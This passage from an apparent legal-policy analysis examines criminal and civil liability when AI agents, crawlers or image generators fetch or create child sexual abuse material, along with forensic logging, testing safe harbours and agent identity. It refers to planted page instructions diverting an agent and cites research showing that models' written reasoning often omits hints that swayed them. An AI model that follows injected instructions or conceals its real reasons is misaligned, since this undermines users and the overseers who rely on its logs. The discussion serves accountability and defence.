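| Firm's result under negligence | −$250,000 | +$50,000 |
| Firm's result under strict liability | −$250,000 | −$50,000 |

The filter is worth buying because it costs $200,000 and prevents $400,000 of harm. Under negligence, the firm is liable only if it doesn't use the filter, so it installs the filter and keeps $50,000, while the victims bear the remaining $100,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the firm would also have to pay that $100,000. It would then lose $50,000 a year, so it shuts the crawler down.

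If the figures include every benefit and every harm, stopping is the right result, because the filtered crawler produces $250,000 of value at a total cost of $300,000. It keeps running under a negligence rule only because other people pay part of that cost. In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell explained this by distinguishing how carefully people do something from how much they do it. A negligence rule can lead people to take the right level of care and still do too much of the activity.

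Shutting down the crawler is the wrong result if it provides more than $50,000 of benefits to people outside the firm. If the firm gives its dataset to medical researchers and they gain $80,000 from it, society is $30,000 better off with the crawler running. A subsidy or a fee from the researchers could keep it running under strict liability, but somebody would have to arrange one. Shutting it down would also achieve little if its customers moved to a foreign competitor with no filter.

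Strict liability also gives a firm a financial reason to find better precautions. If a further $30,000 change reduced the remaining harm from $100,000 to $10,000, the firm would earn $10,000 after all costs and could stay in business. Under negligence, it would have no financial reason to make the change unless a court was likely to treat it as part of reasonable care.

These results assume that victims recover for all their harm, but people shown in illegal pictures may never learn that a crawler copied the pictures. If victims recovered only a quarter of their losses, a strictly liable firm would earn $125,000 without the filter and $25,000 with it. Under negligence, the firm would earn $125,000 without the filter and $50,000 with it, so neither rule would give it a financial reason to install the filter. A regulator that inspected filters might achieve more than either rule.

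### Overblocking, small operators and blame

The fear of overblocking applies the *Smith* argument to software. A strictly liable firm faces a penalty for each illegal file it misses but loses very little when it discards a lawful one. Suppose a filter's ordinary setting misses 10 of the crawler's 1,000 illegal files and wrongly removes a million lawful ones, while a stricter setting misses only one but removes 50 million. The firm might well choose the stricter setting, because it would still have 950 million pictures. The lawful pictures lost would disproportionately include medical photographs and family pictures from the beach, which a filter is more likely to flag wrongly than pictures of furniture.

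Craigslist closed its American personal ads in March 2018, days after Congress passed a law that exposed websites to more liability for sex trafficking. The law did not impose strict liability, which suggests that legal uncertainty alone can make a company remove lawful content. Removing pictures from a training set harms the public less than closing a service that people use, so overblocking is a stronger objection to strict liability for agents and hosts than for the crawler.

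A $200,000 filter is a minor expense for a company that earns $25 million, but a small operator, such as a university group with a budget of $150,000, cannot buy it. A negligence rule could also keep the group from operating, if a court decided that a reasonable operator would have the filter. Strict liability adds the cost of any harm that occurs despite the filter, or of insurance against it. It may also be least effective against the operators who worry regulators most, because a company with almost no assets can go bankrupt instead of paying. Compulsory insurance would address this problem, but it would make entry more expensive for everyone else.

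Neither objection rules out strict civil liability, since legislators could subsidise shared filters or limit damages for small non-profit projects. Criminal punishment without blame is harder to justify. A company can pay for an accident without having done anything shameful, but a conviction for possessing CSAM can ruin a person's life. Lord Reid's concern about stigma therefore applies fully to an engineer whose software saved a file that nobody had seen.

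His alternative of gross negligence looks more promising for criminal law. Prosecutors could use it against an operator that ignored obvious warnings, even if they could not prove that anyone knew about a particular file, and an operator that took ordinary care would not be liable. Nobody would be punished for the image pipeline's first illegal picture if the retailer and the developer had both been careful. Strict civil liability might not help either, because if a generated picture shows no real person, there may be nobody with a loss to claim for.

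## Duties after illegal material is found, and permission to test

A retailer that took reasonable care is probably blameless when its software saves an illegal picture, but that changes when an employee opens the file. The retailer already controlled the file, and now it knows what the file shows. Knowledge was usually the missing element in a possession charge, so the retailer can now commit a crime by leaving the file where it is.

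### The American defence for one or two images

US federal law gives some people charged with possessing CSAM a defence. Under section 2252A(d) of the federal criminal code, reproduced in Justia's *2001 US Code* (2001), the person must have had fewer than three images and, promptly and in good faith, either taken reasonable steps to destroy each one or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and given it access to them. They must not have kept any image or let anyone except law enforcement see it.

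The research agent's deployer seems to qualify for the defence, because intruders planted only one picture. But the deployer might have three copies of it, in the browser cache, a screenshot and the agent's memory files. The statute refers to an "image or copy thereof", which suggests that a copy does not count as another image. However, in *United States v. McNerney* (2011), a federal appeals court counted duplicate files separately when calculating a sentence. If a court applied that method here, the three copies would count as three images and the deployer would lose the defence.

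The rule against showing the image to anyone else is also easy to break. An engineer who is unsure what a picture shows might send it to a colleague or the company's lawyer, as a sensible employee would with most problems. Under a literal reading of the statute, the engineer would then lose the defence.

The retailer can use a matching defence in section 1466A, the obscenity statute that covers generated images (official text on GovInfo). That defence also applies only to possession of fewer than three images.

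Neither defence helps the crawler's operator, which holds about a thousand illegal files. The limit on the number of files makes sense for individuals, since a person with two stray images is more likely to be innocent than a person with hundreds. But for a crawler, the number mostly reflects how much of the web it copied. Prosecutors might well decline to charge an operator that reported its files immediately, but the operator would be relying on their discretion.

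### Is a file that an agent fetched "unsolicited"?

English law sets no limit on the number of images. Once someone has looked at the file, the holder can no longer use the section 160 defence of not having seen it. The holder must then show either a legitimate reason for having the photograph, or that it arrived unrequested and was not kept for an unreasonable time.

Keeping a file locked away until the police collect it is a good example of a legitimate reason. That explanation becomes less believable if the company waits three months to call them. Guidance agreed between prosecutors and police chiefs for people who handle such images at work also gives weight to prompt reporting and secure storage.

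The defence for unrequested photographs is harder to apply to an agent. It fails if the accused, or someone on their behalf, asked for the photograph. Parliament used similar wording for several new offences in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* but did not say whether a request by software counts.

A browser sends a separate request for almost every picture on a page. If those requests count, the research agent requested the planted image on the deployer's behalf. But a person who opened the same page by hand would have requested it too. The defence would then protect people who receive illegal pictures by post or email, but almost nobody who comes across them on the web.

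A better reading depends on what the person wanted. Someone who orders a holiday brochure and finds an illegal photograph in it did not ask for the photograph. Likewise, the deployer asked for rental prices, not the planted image. The same would probably be true if the user had told the agent to save every photograph of each property, since the planted image does not show a property. The crawler's operator has a much weaker argument because it asked for every picture its software could find.

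A court could treat an agent's request as the deployer's own, so arguing that an agent cannot ask for anything on a person's behalf would not help the deployer.

### What American online services must do

Online services have a duty to report, though they may also have a defence. Section 2258A requires a provider to report apparent CSAM offences to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after it gains "actual knowledge" of the facts (Counsel Stack, *Reporting requirements of providers*).

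The U.S. *REPORT Act* (2024) strengthened these rules by requiring providers to preserve what they reported for a year instead of 90 days. Research by Riana Pfefferkorn and her colleagues at Stanford had found that the shorter period made it hard for police to pursue cases, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025).

According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a provider with at least 100 million monthly users faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report and up to $1 million after that. For smaller providers, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000. Providers must store the preserved images securely and may keep them for longer than a year.

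Providers do not have to look for CSAM, so a developer that never scans its customers' screenshots may never have anything to report.

Federal law also limits providers' liability for reporting and preserving images, as Counsel Stack's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* sets out. The protection extends to their employees but has exceptions, including one for intentional misconduct. Without this protection, providers that obeyed the preservation rule could be liable for knowingly keeping CSAM for a year.

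Only a "provider" has these duties and this protection. The term covers communication services and companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. Many people who run agents and pipelines offer none of these services.

| Who finds the material | Must they report it under section 2258A? | What protects them while they hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer whose public service stored the screenshot | Probably | The limit on providers' liability |
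| Firm that uses the research agent only for its own staff | No | The defence for fewer than three images |
| Crawler's operator | No | No specific defence, because it has too many files |
| Retailer with one generated picture | No | The matching defence in section 1466A |
| Researcher who downloaded a contaminated dataset | No | No specific defence, unless there are only one or two images |

Anyone in the table can report voluntarily, but the crawler's operator and the researcher would be telling the authorities that they hold illegal files, without the protection that a large online service has when it makes the same report.

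Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which drew on interviews with 52 people, including platform staff, police and victims, found that mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover but do not systematically try to work out whether AI made it. The National Center and the police have to do that. The retailer could save investigators a search for a child who does not exist by telling them that its own software generated the picture.

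### Deleting the file or keeping it

Keeping an illegal file after finding it prolongs possession, but deleting it may destroy evidence about the person who put it online or the child it shows.

In *United States v. Russell* (2007), a Connecticut church found CSAM on an employee's laptop and consulted a lawyer, who destroyed the computer. The FBI had already begun investigating. Prosecutors charged the lawyer with obstruction of justice, and he pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of concealing a felony. Destroying an image can be a defence to possession, but a person who does so to hinder an investigation can still face a different charge.

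For an American deployer with one or two images, reporting is the safer of the two options in section 2252A(d) because it satisfies the defence and lets the police decide what happens to the evidence. A provider has to preserve the material anyway. The crawler's operator has no such rule. It could block access to the affected files, call the police and ask for written instructions, but no provision in the possession statute guarantees that this will be enough.

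Where an image came from is often more useful evidence than the image itself. The National Center complained that Amazon's reports did not include this information. A deployer that records the web address, the time and the file's hash can pass on those details even if the image is gone. It should also suspend any automatic deletion of the relevant logs, because a browser set to wipe its data after each task could erase the address along with the image.

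The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* uses timing to deal with a similar conflict over intimate images of adults. A court will be able to make an offender delete such images, but cannot require irrecoverable deletion until the time for an appeal has passed. That power is not yet in force. It applies only after a conviction, and a company that has just found a file has no equivalent timetable.

### The developer whom Google banned

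Individuals have little protection. According to a December 2025 report by 404 Media, an independent app developer was testing software that detects nude images and uploaded the NudeNet dataset to his Google Drive, not knowing that it contained CSAM. Google detected the illegal images and suspended his account, which cut him off from his email and from services his apps depended on.

He reported the dataset to a child-protection organisation, which led to its removal from the academic site that distributed it. Google rejected his appeal but restored the account after 404 Media asked about the case, and said its review should have found that the upload was not malicious.

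Google had good reason to act on the images, since it is a provider and had found CSAM on its servers, but it misjudged the person who uploaded them. Matching files does not let a scanner distinguish a researcher with a contaminated dataset from a collector. The developer also could not use the American defence, because NudeNet contained far more than two suspected images. Criminal law protected him because he had not known about them, but that did not stop Google, a private company, from closing his account.

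The suspension also shows why advice to preserve evidence can be hard to follow. A person who keeps a dataset in the cloud can lose access to it before they learn which files were flagged. They may then be unable to delete the files, hand them over or show where they came from.

### Why a safety test can be a crime

After one illegal picture, the retailer will want to know how likely another is. It could run the image generator on ordinary product descriptions and count the illegal pictures. As with the crawler's collection, if a fraction *p* of pictures is illegal, the chance of seeing none falls to 5% after about 3/*p* pictures. To be 95% confident that fewer than one picture in a million is illegal, the retailer would need to generate about 3 million pictures without finding an illegal one, which is 300 nights of the pipeline's normal output.

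Repeating the exact description that led to the illegal picture would reveal more with far fewer pictures, but it carries the same legal risk as knowingly letting the pipeline do so.

This problem is more serious for developers when they do red teaming, in which testers imitate people who want to misuse a model. A tester who asks for CSAM cannot claim, as most of the people in the earlier examples can, not to have known what the software would fetch or generate.

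Pfefferkorn told Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, that in the United States a tester's prompt is technically a request to produce illegal material, and that if the model complies, the tester possesses the result. Her research found that employees feared prison for doing their jobs and that companies feared prosecution and bad publicity.

The legal risk of testing depends on the image the model produces. Under *Free Speech Coalition*, the First Amendment protects a wholly virtual image that is not obscene, so some successful tests would produce nothing illegal. But testers cannot know in advance what a model will return, and an image that shows an identifiable child has much less protection. The defence for fewer than three images helps little, because it covers only possession, not production, and a thorough test needs far more than two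 attempts.

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) compares what different groups may do under US law. Developers can use hashes of known CSAM but generally cannot hold the images or generate new ones. Reporting hotlines can hold the images but cannot test whether a model generates more. Only law enforcement can do both, and it may lack the money or technical skill, so the people best able to design a test mostly cannot run it.

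Developers can test with harmless substitutes instead of illegal material. Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blonde people without glasses and non-blonde people with glasses. The models then produced blonde people wearing glasses, a combination that was not in the training data. Removing illegal pictures from a dataset may therefore not be enough, because a model may combine lawful things it learned separately into something unlawful.

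The results also varied widely with the test setup. With 750 pictures of glasses in the training data, about 0.1% of outputs showed the combination, and with 1,000 pictures, 1.5% did. In a related experiment with black hair and a different way of generating images, more than 25% of outputs showed it with only 250 pictures of glasses. A low score on a substitute test is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot produce the illegal material itself.

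Buyers may not learn whether a developer tested at all. Kale and colleagues checked the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators and found specific discussion of CSAM only for OpenAI's two Sora models. They note that a developer may have unpublished safeguards, but a retailer choosing a generator would still have little information to judge by.

### Proposals for American testers

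Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that would let AI companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Mithani reports that Arkansas's possession law already has an exception for such testing, but a state cannot protect anyone from federal charges.

The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a letter saying it will not prosecute honest testers. In 2022, it made a similar announcement that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking statute. But a later administration could withdraw the letter, so it would protect testers less reliably than a statute would.

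One objection is that offenders might pose as testers. Pfefferkorn responds by proposing to protect only a company's employees and contractors. That would make abuse harder but leave out independent researchers, including people like the app developer whom Google banned. Pfefferkorn has also met political resistance from people who think a safe harbour would help large technology companies when Congress should be punishing them.

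A safe harbour would not make an unwilling company run tests. The Pixel Envy blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change but doubts that xAI is much interested in making Grok safer. Fear of prosecution is a good explanation for missing tests at a cautious company, but a much weaker one at a company that advertises its model as unfiltered.

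No federal safe harbour appears to have become law in 2026. In July, Kale and colleagues were still asking policymakers for a secure way to let approved institutions run these tests.

### Britain's authorised testers

The UK went further in November 2025, when ministers proposed a defence for approved testers. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explained that companies were "legally blocked" from testing or faced significant legal risk, and so could not check whether their safeguards worked. An earlier version of the bill had covered only CSAM, but the government widened it to include extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

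Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026. They let ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences, including making and possessing indecent photographs of children. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees. The regulations can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable with a fine. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The government also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

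The sections do not authorise anyone until ministers make regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. There is no clear evidence that this had happened by early December 2026. Until then, a British developer that deliberately prompts its model for CSAM has no more protection than it had before the Act.

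Even a finished scheme would have limits. The list of offences covers sexual and obscene material but not section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, so someone testing whether a model produces information useful to terrorists would have to rely on that section's defence of reasonable excuse. A British authorisation would not bind American prosecutors, which matters if the model runs on servers in the United States. A retailer that wants to check one product description is unlikely to find it worthwhile to apply, pay a fee and meet the conditions. The retailer could more realistically stop using the description and ask the generator's developer, preferably one that ministers have authorised, to investigate.

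## Records that show who did what

A company that finds an illegal file may later have to prove when it learned about the file and what it did next. Most of the evidence will be automatic software logs, because nobody was watching the agent work. Engineers usually design these logs for fixing faults, so a log may list every slow page and failed download but not who requested the task or who read an alert. Engineers who want a log that can settle who was responsible have to design it around the questions a court would ask.

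### A record for each legal question

Suppose the research agent works overnight and its deployer runs software that scans every download. The table shows what good records would contain.

| Legal question | Record that would answer it | Entry for the research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the task, and what did they ask for? | The exact instruction, the account that sent it and the time | At 22:15 on 3 May, a user's account asked for prices on 40 rental sites |
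| What was the agent permitted to do? | The settings in force at the time, and who chose them | It could open public pages; an engineer last changed the settings in March |
| Which step fetched or produced the file? | The step number, web address, time and hash, and whether a person or software took the step | At 03:00 on 4 May, step 212 opened the 27th site and the browser cached the planted image |
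| Who could open it? | The location of each copy, the people with access and every opening | Three of the deployer's engineers could open the cached copy, but none did; the developer held a screenshot |
| Who was alerted, and when? | The time of each alert, and when a person first opened it | The scanner wrote an alert at 03:01 on 4 May; an employee opened it at 09:10 on 15 June |
| What happened next? | Each decision to block, report or delete, and who made it | The employee suspended automatic deletion at 09:25 and called the police at 09:40 |

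The user's instruction is evidence of intent and helps show whether anyone requested the picture. The settings help show whether the deployer took a known risk, but only if the log preserves them as they were that night. Otherwise, an engineer who tightens the settings after the incident could erase the best evidence of what the agent was allowed to do.

The two times in the alert row matter most to the deployer. If the log recorded only when the scanner wrote the alert, the deployer would appear to have known about the image for six weeks. The second time shows that nobody had read the alert during those weeks, which helps to answer a charge of knowing possession.

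The image pipeline's log needs different details to answer the third question, because no website supplied the file. It should record the product description, the generator's version and the random number the generator started from. With all three, an engineer can sometimes reproduce a picture exactly, which helps trace the cause, but reproducing an illegal picture would create another one.

### Twelve seconds with a message open

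Small details in a log can decide a case. Novlett Robyn Williams, the senior Metropolitan Police officer convicted by a jury in 2019, said she had never seen the video on her phone. The Court of Appeal's *William & Ors v R* (2021) sets out the evidence against her. Her sister had sent the video to 17 people in February 2018, with a note saying she hoped the man responsible would get life in prison. Prosecutors did not suggest that either woman had a sexual interest in it.

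The phone's records allowed the prosecution to reconstruct what happened around the time she opened the chat:

- The sister's note reached Williams's phone at 11:00.
- Williams opened the chat at 11:44, and the video's preview was on her screen for 12 seconds.
- Within a minute of opening the chat, she rang her sister, who did not answer.
- Eleven seconds later, she typed "Please call" directly below the preview.
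- At 19:00, the sisters spoke for 3 minutes and 22 seconds.

The experts also established that the phone had been on Wi-Fi, so the preview would have been sharp. They could not demonstrate this on the original phone, so the jury saw an agreed reconstruction on a computer screen.

Williams replied that having a picture open on her screen did not mean she had taken it in. The trial judge accepted the distinction and reminded the jury that a person does not necessarily see everything visible on a screen. But Williams admitted that she knew she had received something and could open it, so she had to prove her defence. The jury did not believe her. She was sentenced to 200 hours of unpaid work, and the Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal.

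Gillespie observes that juries in such cases rarely have to know directly what someone was thinking, because other evidence shows how credible a denial is. The call is more persuasive than the 12 seconds of display, since a phone can display a picture while nobody is looking, but a person usually has a reason to ring someone urgently. The sister had also sent a message asking whether "it" had been reported.

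An agent would weaken part of this evidence. If Williams had used an assistant that opened her messages to summarise them, her phone could have recorded the same 12-second opening of the chat while she was in another room. A deployer's dashboard could likewise display a thumbnail all night in an empty office. Logs therefore need to separate what software opened from what a person opened, and a person's reaction will often be better evidence of knowledge than either kind of record.

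### When the accused blames the software

Defendants blamed software for illegal files long before AI agents existed. In the "Trojan defence", the accused says that a hidden malicious program, or someone controlling the computer through one, committed the offence.

In 2001 an attack severely slowed the Port of Houston's web systems. Both sides at Aaron Caffrey's trial in London agreed that the attack came from his home computer, but Caffrey said that intruders had used a Trojan to take control of it. Examiners found attack tools on the machine but no trace of a Trojan. The defence argued that a Trojan could have wiped itself, and a prosecution expert said that no such technology existed. According to The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (2003), the jury took three hours to acquit him.

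The prosecution's expert, Neil Barrett, hoped to persuade the jury that an intruder would have left "footprints", and complained afterwards that it is difficult to prove something has not happened. His argument depends on the log being reliable, and an intruder who controls a computer may be able to edit its records. The defence said an intruder had done this.

Investigators also used to search mainly for the illegal item itself, and much less for how it had arrived, as Brenner, Carrier and Henninger (2005), in *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases*, explain. They compare this to finding a gun in a house and arresting the owner without checking for a break-in. A thorough examiner would check several things:

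- **Ways in.** Was there a password, and which programs could accept connections from other computers?
- **Programs that start by themselves.** A computer's start-up files may list software that the owner never knowingly installed.
- **What any malware could do.** An examiner needs to know when it arrived, whether it ran and whether it could download files.
- **Signs of tampering.** If entry 20 in a file table is blank while entries 1 to 19 and 21 to 294 are valid, someone may have wiped it.
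- **Records held elsewhere.** An internet provider's logs may show the traffic that brought the file, and an intruder on the home computer cannot easily alter them.

Michael Fiola's case shows how much can depend on a second examination. In 2007 his employer, a Massachusetts state agency, noticed that his work laptop was using about four and a half times as much data as his colleagues'. A technician found CSAM in the folder that stores images viewed online. The agency fired Fiola, and prosecutors charged him with possession. ITBusiness.ca reports that an initial state examination found he was probably responsible.

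Fiola and his wife spent $250,000 fighting the charge. Their examiner found that the laptop was programmed to visit as many as 40 illegal sites a minute, according to Associated Press' *Framed for child porn — by a PC virus*. Illegal material arrived on the laptop for an hour and a half one evening while the couple were out at dinner. Prosecutors ran another test, which supported the defence's findings, and dropped the charge 11 months after filing it.

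Steel (2014) points out in *Technical Soddi Defenses* that the malware named in the defence report had no known connection with CSAM and that some of the report's conclusions went beyond the evidence. But Steel reaches no firm conclusion about the laptop, because the state's first examination was not public and was not carried out by forensic specialists. The speed of the visits and the dinner still look like good reasons to doubt that Fiola was browsing, whichever program was responsible.

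The Trojan defence rarely wins in court. In ten years of published American cases, Steel found no acquittal where it was the main defence. Some of these claims may still have been true, because cases like Fiola's end before trial and never appear as acquittals. In another American case, the defence argued that malware on a 16-year-old's computer was responsible, but a later examination found that the malware had arrived after the alleged offences and could not have secretly downloaded the pictures.

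### Most of the files arrived automatically

A more recent English case is closer to the problem of agents. In early 2022, police arrested a man after a tip from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. An examiner later found CSAM on his iPhone and Android phone, and the man said that someone had hacked them. *R v F (2025)* (Ali, 2025) describes the investigation from the perspective of an expert witness in the case.

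Ali first considered whether hacking was plausible. The defence relied on mobile data that the phone had apparently used while its owner was in custody. This turned out to be normal background use that the network had added together on the bill. Stolen passwords could not explain the files, because the app that held the files required control of a phone number. An intruder would also have needed rare and expensive ways into two different operating systems. Ali then searched copies of both phones for traces of known spyware. The only matches came from the defendant's web research into security and monitoring tools.

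Most of the files on the phones were in the cache of Telegram, a messaging app that automatically downloads media sent to a group. The defendant had asked to join a group, and its members then shared CSAM. Ali concluded that the defendant had intentionally copied some of the material, but that the app had downloaded "the vast majority" without him intending it.

At the trial in late 2025, the defendant accepted that nobody had hacked him but said that friends had used his phones while he was intoxicated. The prosecutor responded with records of requests for illegal images over Christmas, when the defendant would have been at home. When the jurors asked about intent, the judge told them that to convict on any count, they had to be sure he had intended to download at least one image in that count's category. They convicted him on every count less than an hour later.

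One trial judge's direction does not bind other courts, but it is consistent with the rule in *Atkins* that making an image must be intentional. The request to join the group, the copied files and the messages at Christmas connected the defendant to the thousands of automatic downloads, which did not prove the case by themselves.

Investigators will need the same kind of connection when the software is an agent. Browsing at forty sites a minute helped clear Fiola because no person browses that fast. That speed could be ordinary for an agent, including one whose user had asked it for illegal pictures, so timing can show that software acted but not who wanted it to. If a user says a tampered page diverted the agent, an examiner should look for the planted instruction in the text the agent read and check that the agent read it before the download.

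### Logging a file without keeping it

A deployer can record which file its agent fetched, without putting another copy in the log, by storing the file's hash. SHA-256, a widely used hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. The same file always produces the same code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. An engineer can therefore read the log safely, and the police can later check whether a file they have seized is the one the agent downloaded.

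Changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different SHA-256 hash. In the rental example, the cached image and the screenshot that shows it have unrelated hashes, so the log has to link them another way, such as by labelling both with the number of the step that created them, 212. Child-protection organisations also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. These can find altered copies, but they can also match an innocent picture by mistake.

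A hash is much less useful for the image pipeline. The illegal picture the pipeline generated is new, so its hash will not be on any list of known material. If the retailer deletes the picture before anyone else examines it, the hash can prove that a particular file existed but not what it showed.

Hashing does not make personal information anonymous. Someone who has the hash of a phone number can recover the number by hashing possible phone numbers until one matches.

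### Making alterations visible

Caffrey's defence depended on the possibility that an intruder had edited the logs. A chained log makes such editing easier to detect, because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If *H* is the method that computes a hash, then:

hash of entry *n* = *H*(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

The table uses invented four-character hashes to keep the example short.

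| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User sets the task, 3 May, 22:15 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Browser caches the image, 4 May, 03:00 | 7c1e | a904 |
| 3 | Scanner writes an alert, 4 May, 03:01 | a904 | 3d58 |
| 4 | Employee opens the alert, 15 June, 09:10 | 3d58 | e61b |

Suppose a manager wants to hide the six-week delay and changes the date in entry 3 to 15 June. The hash of entry 3 would no longer be 3d58, so it would not match the value stored in entry 4. Deleting entry 3 would also break the chain, because the hash stored in entry 4 would not match the entry now before it.

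But a manager who controls the whole log can recalculate the hashes. After changing entry 3, the manager computes its new hash, puts that into entry 4 and rehashes entry 4, which makes the chain consistent again. Deleting entry 4 is even easier, since the first three entries still form a consistent chain.

The remedy is to give an outsider a copy of the latest hash. If an auditor holds e61b, the manager cannot produce an altered log that ends in the same value. The auditor needs only those few characters, which reveal nothing about the user, the website or the picture. The manager could still rewrite anything logged since the last copy, so if the deployer sent a new one every hour, at most an hour of entries would be open to change.

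A chained log protects entries only after they are written, so if the software recorded the wrong user at 22:15, the chain will preserve that mistake.

### Which agent, acting for whom?

A website may be unable to tell a customer from an agent logged in to the customer's account. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier lets the website recognize an agent and can link to information about the system and who runs it.

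*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. It compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the aircraft model. This matters to an investigator because thousands of customers may use the same research agent on the same night, but only one session opened the tampered page.

An identifier does not prove that the user authorised what the agent did. Tobin South and colleagues addressed this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extended the systems people already use to log in to one website through an account with another company. Their design uses three digital credentials:

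- One identifies the user.
- One identifies the agent.
- One records that the user has delegated authority to that agent, with limits on what it may do and for how long.

A digital signature lets a website check that the delegation is genuine and that nobody has altered it. In the rental example, the credential might let the agent read prices until midnight but not make bookings. If the agent made one anyway, the record would show that it had exceeded its authority. The same credential would be little help in deciding who was responsible for the planted image, because the user had permitted the agent to open the page and neither had advance information about what was on it.

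A signature also proves only that someone used the user's key. The key may have been stolen, or the user may have clicked "Allow" without reading the terms. Offenders have little reason to use an agent that identifies itself, unless websites block agents that do not.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical standards can show that someone authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the authority was valid. The paper proposes a registry that ties every agent to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal terms that software checks each time the agent acts. The registry would help a victim find someone to sue, but it would not show that the registered owner was at fault. An owner who had taken every reasonable precaution could still have a good defence.

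### The EU's logging rules

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and allow the provider and the deployer to monitor how it works. Articles 19 and 26 will require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

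These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

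Stand-alone systems count as high-risk if they are used for a listed purpose, such as recruitment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. The list does not cover an agent that compares holiday rentals, a crawler or a retailer's image generator. The same research agent would probably be covered if an employer used it to shortlist job applicants. The rules therefore depend on a system's purpose, even though its risk of downloading an illegal file depends more on which sites it visits.

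A log could comply with the Act and still lack the information needed to answer the questions in the first table. For most systems, Article 12 states what the logs are for but does not list what they must contain. But logs for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. A similar list for web agents would help an investigator more than a general duty to record events.

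Six months may also be too short. The CSAM in the NudeNet dataset was discovered only after about six years. Someone who downloaded the dataset at the start and kept logs for only six months would have had no record of where the files came from.

### Who keeps the log, and who can read it

The deployer usually holds the best records and may also be the defendant. It can choose not to log a step, and a chain of hashes won't reveal the omission. Records from another company are a useful check. If the deployer's log shows no visit to a rental site but the developer's server received a screenshot of it, an investigator will know that the log is incomplete.

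Internal records may also become evidence in the dispute over the 2026 break-ins. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Test results and warnings from before the incidents would help show what the company knew. The risk of such a lawsuit could lead companies to keep fewer records, which is a good reason for regulators to specify the minimum they must keep.

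The more an agent's logs record, the more they may reveal about its user's illnesses, debts and relationships, even if the user has done nothing wrong. A deployer could reduce this intrusion by deleting the full text of pages and conversations sooner than the times, step numbers and hashes. It could also require two employees to approve access to the full text. But the deleted text may be the only evidence that a page contained a planted instruction, so no retention period suits every user.

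Evidence can also be lost when it is split among companies. In the rental example, the deployer has the cache and the alert, the developer has the screenshot, and the website has its own record of the visit. When an employee opens the alert six weeks later, the developer may already have deleted its screenshot under a 30-day limit. The remaining records may use different account names, and their timestamps may not match. Even a one-minute difference could have changed the recorded order of events in Williams's case.

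A shared task number would make the records much easier to join. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a "decision–action lineage", a record that runs from the original data to the action and its effects, with an entry for each time one agent hands work to another. This would be especially useful if the research agent sent a second company's agent to read the rental sites, since each company might otherwise have a record of only part of what happened.

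### An agent's account of its own reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. A log might contain the sentence "I will open this link to check the cleaning fee" just before the agent opens a page with an illegal image. That sentence may not give the full reason for the visit, because a model generates its explanation in the same way as its other text, and the explanation can leave out what actually influenced it.

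*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When they switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39% of the time.

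In other work that year, Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its explanation described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. This did not match its internal activity, in which one part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit.

Newer models have replaced all three, and the newer models' explanations may be more reliable. An investigator still cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is reliable. That matters if a user argues that a planted instruction diverted the agent, because the agent may have followed the instruction without mentioning it.

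Some of what a model writes is useful evidence even if it does not reflect the model's real reasons. Mukherjee and Chang, for example, would use logged warnings to show foresight. If an agent wrote "this site may contain illegal images" and an engineer read it, the engineer had been warned, regardless of why the agent wrote it.

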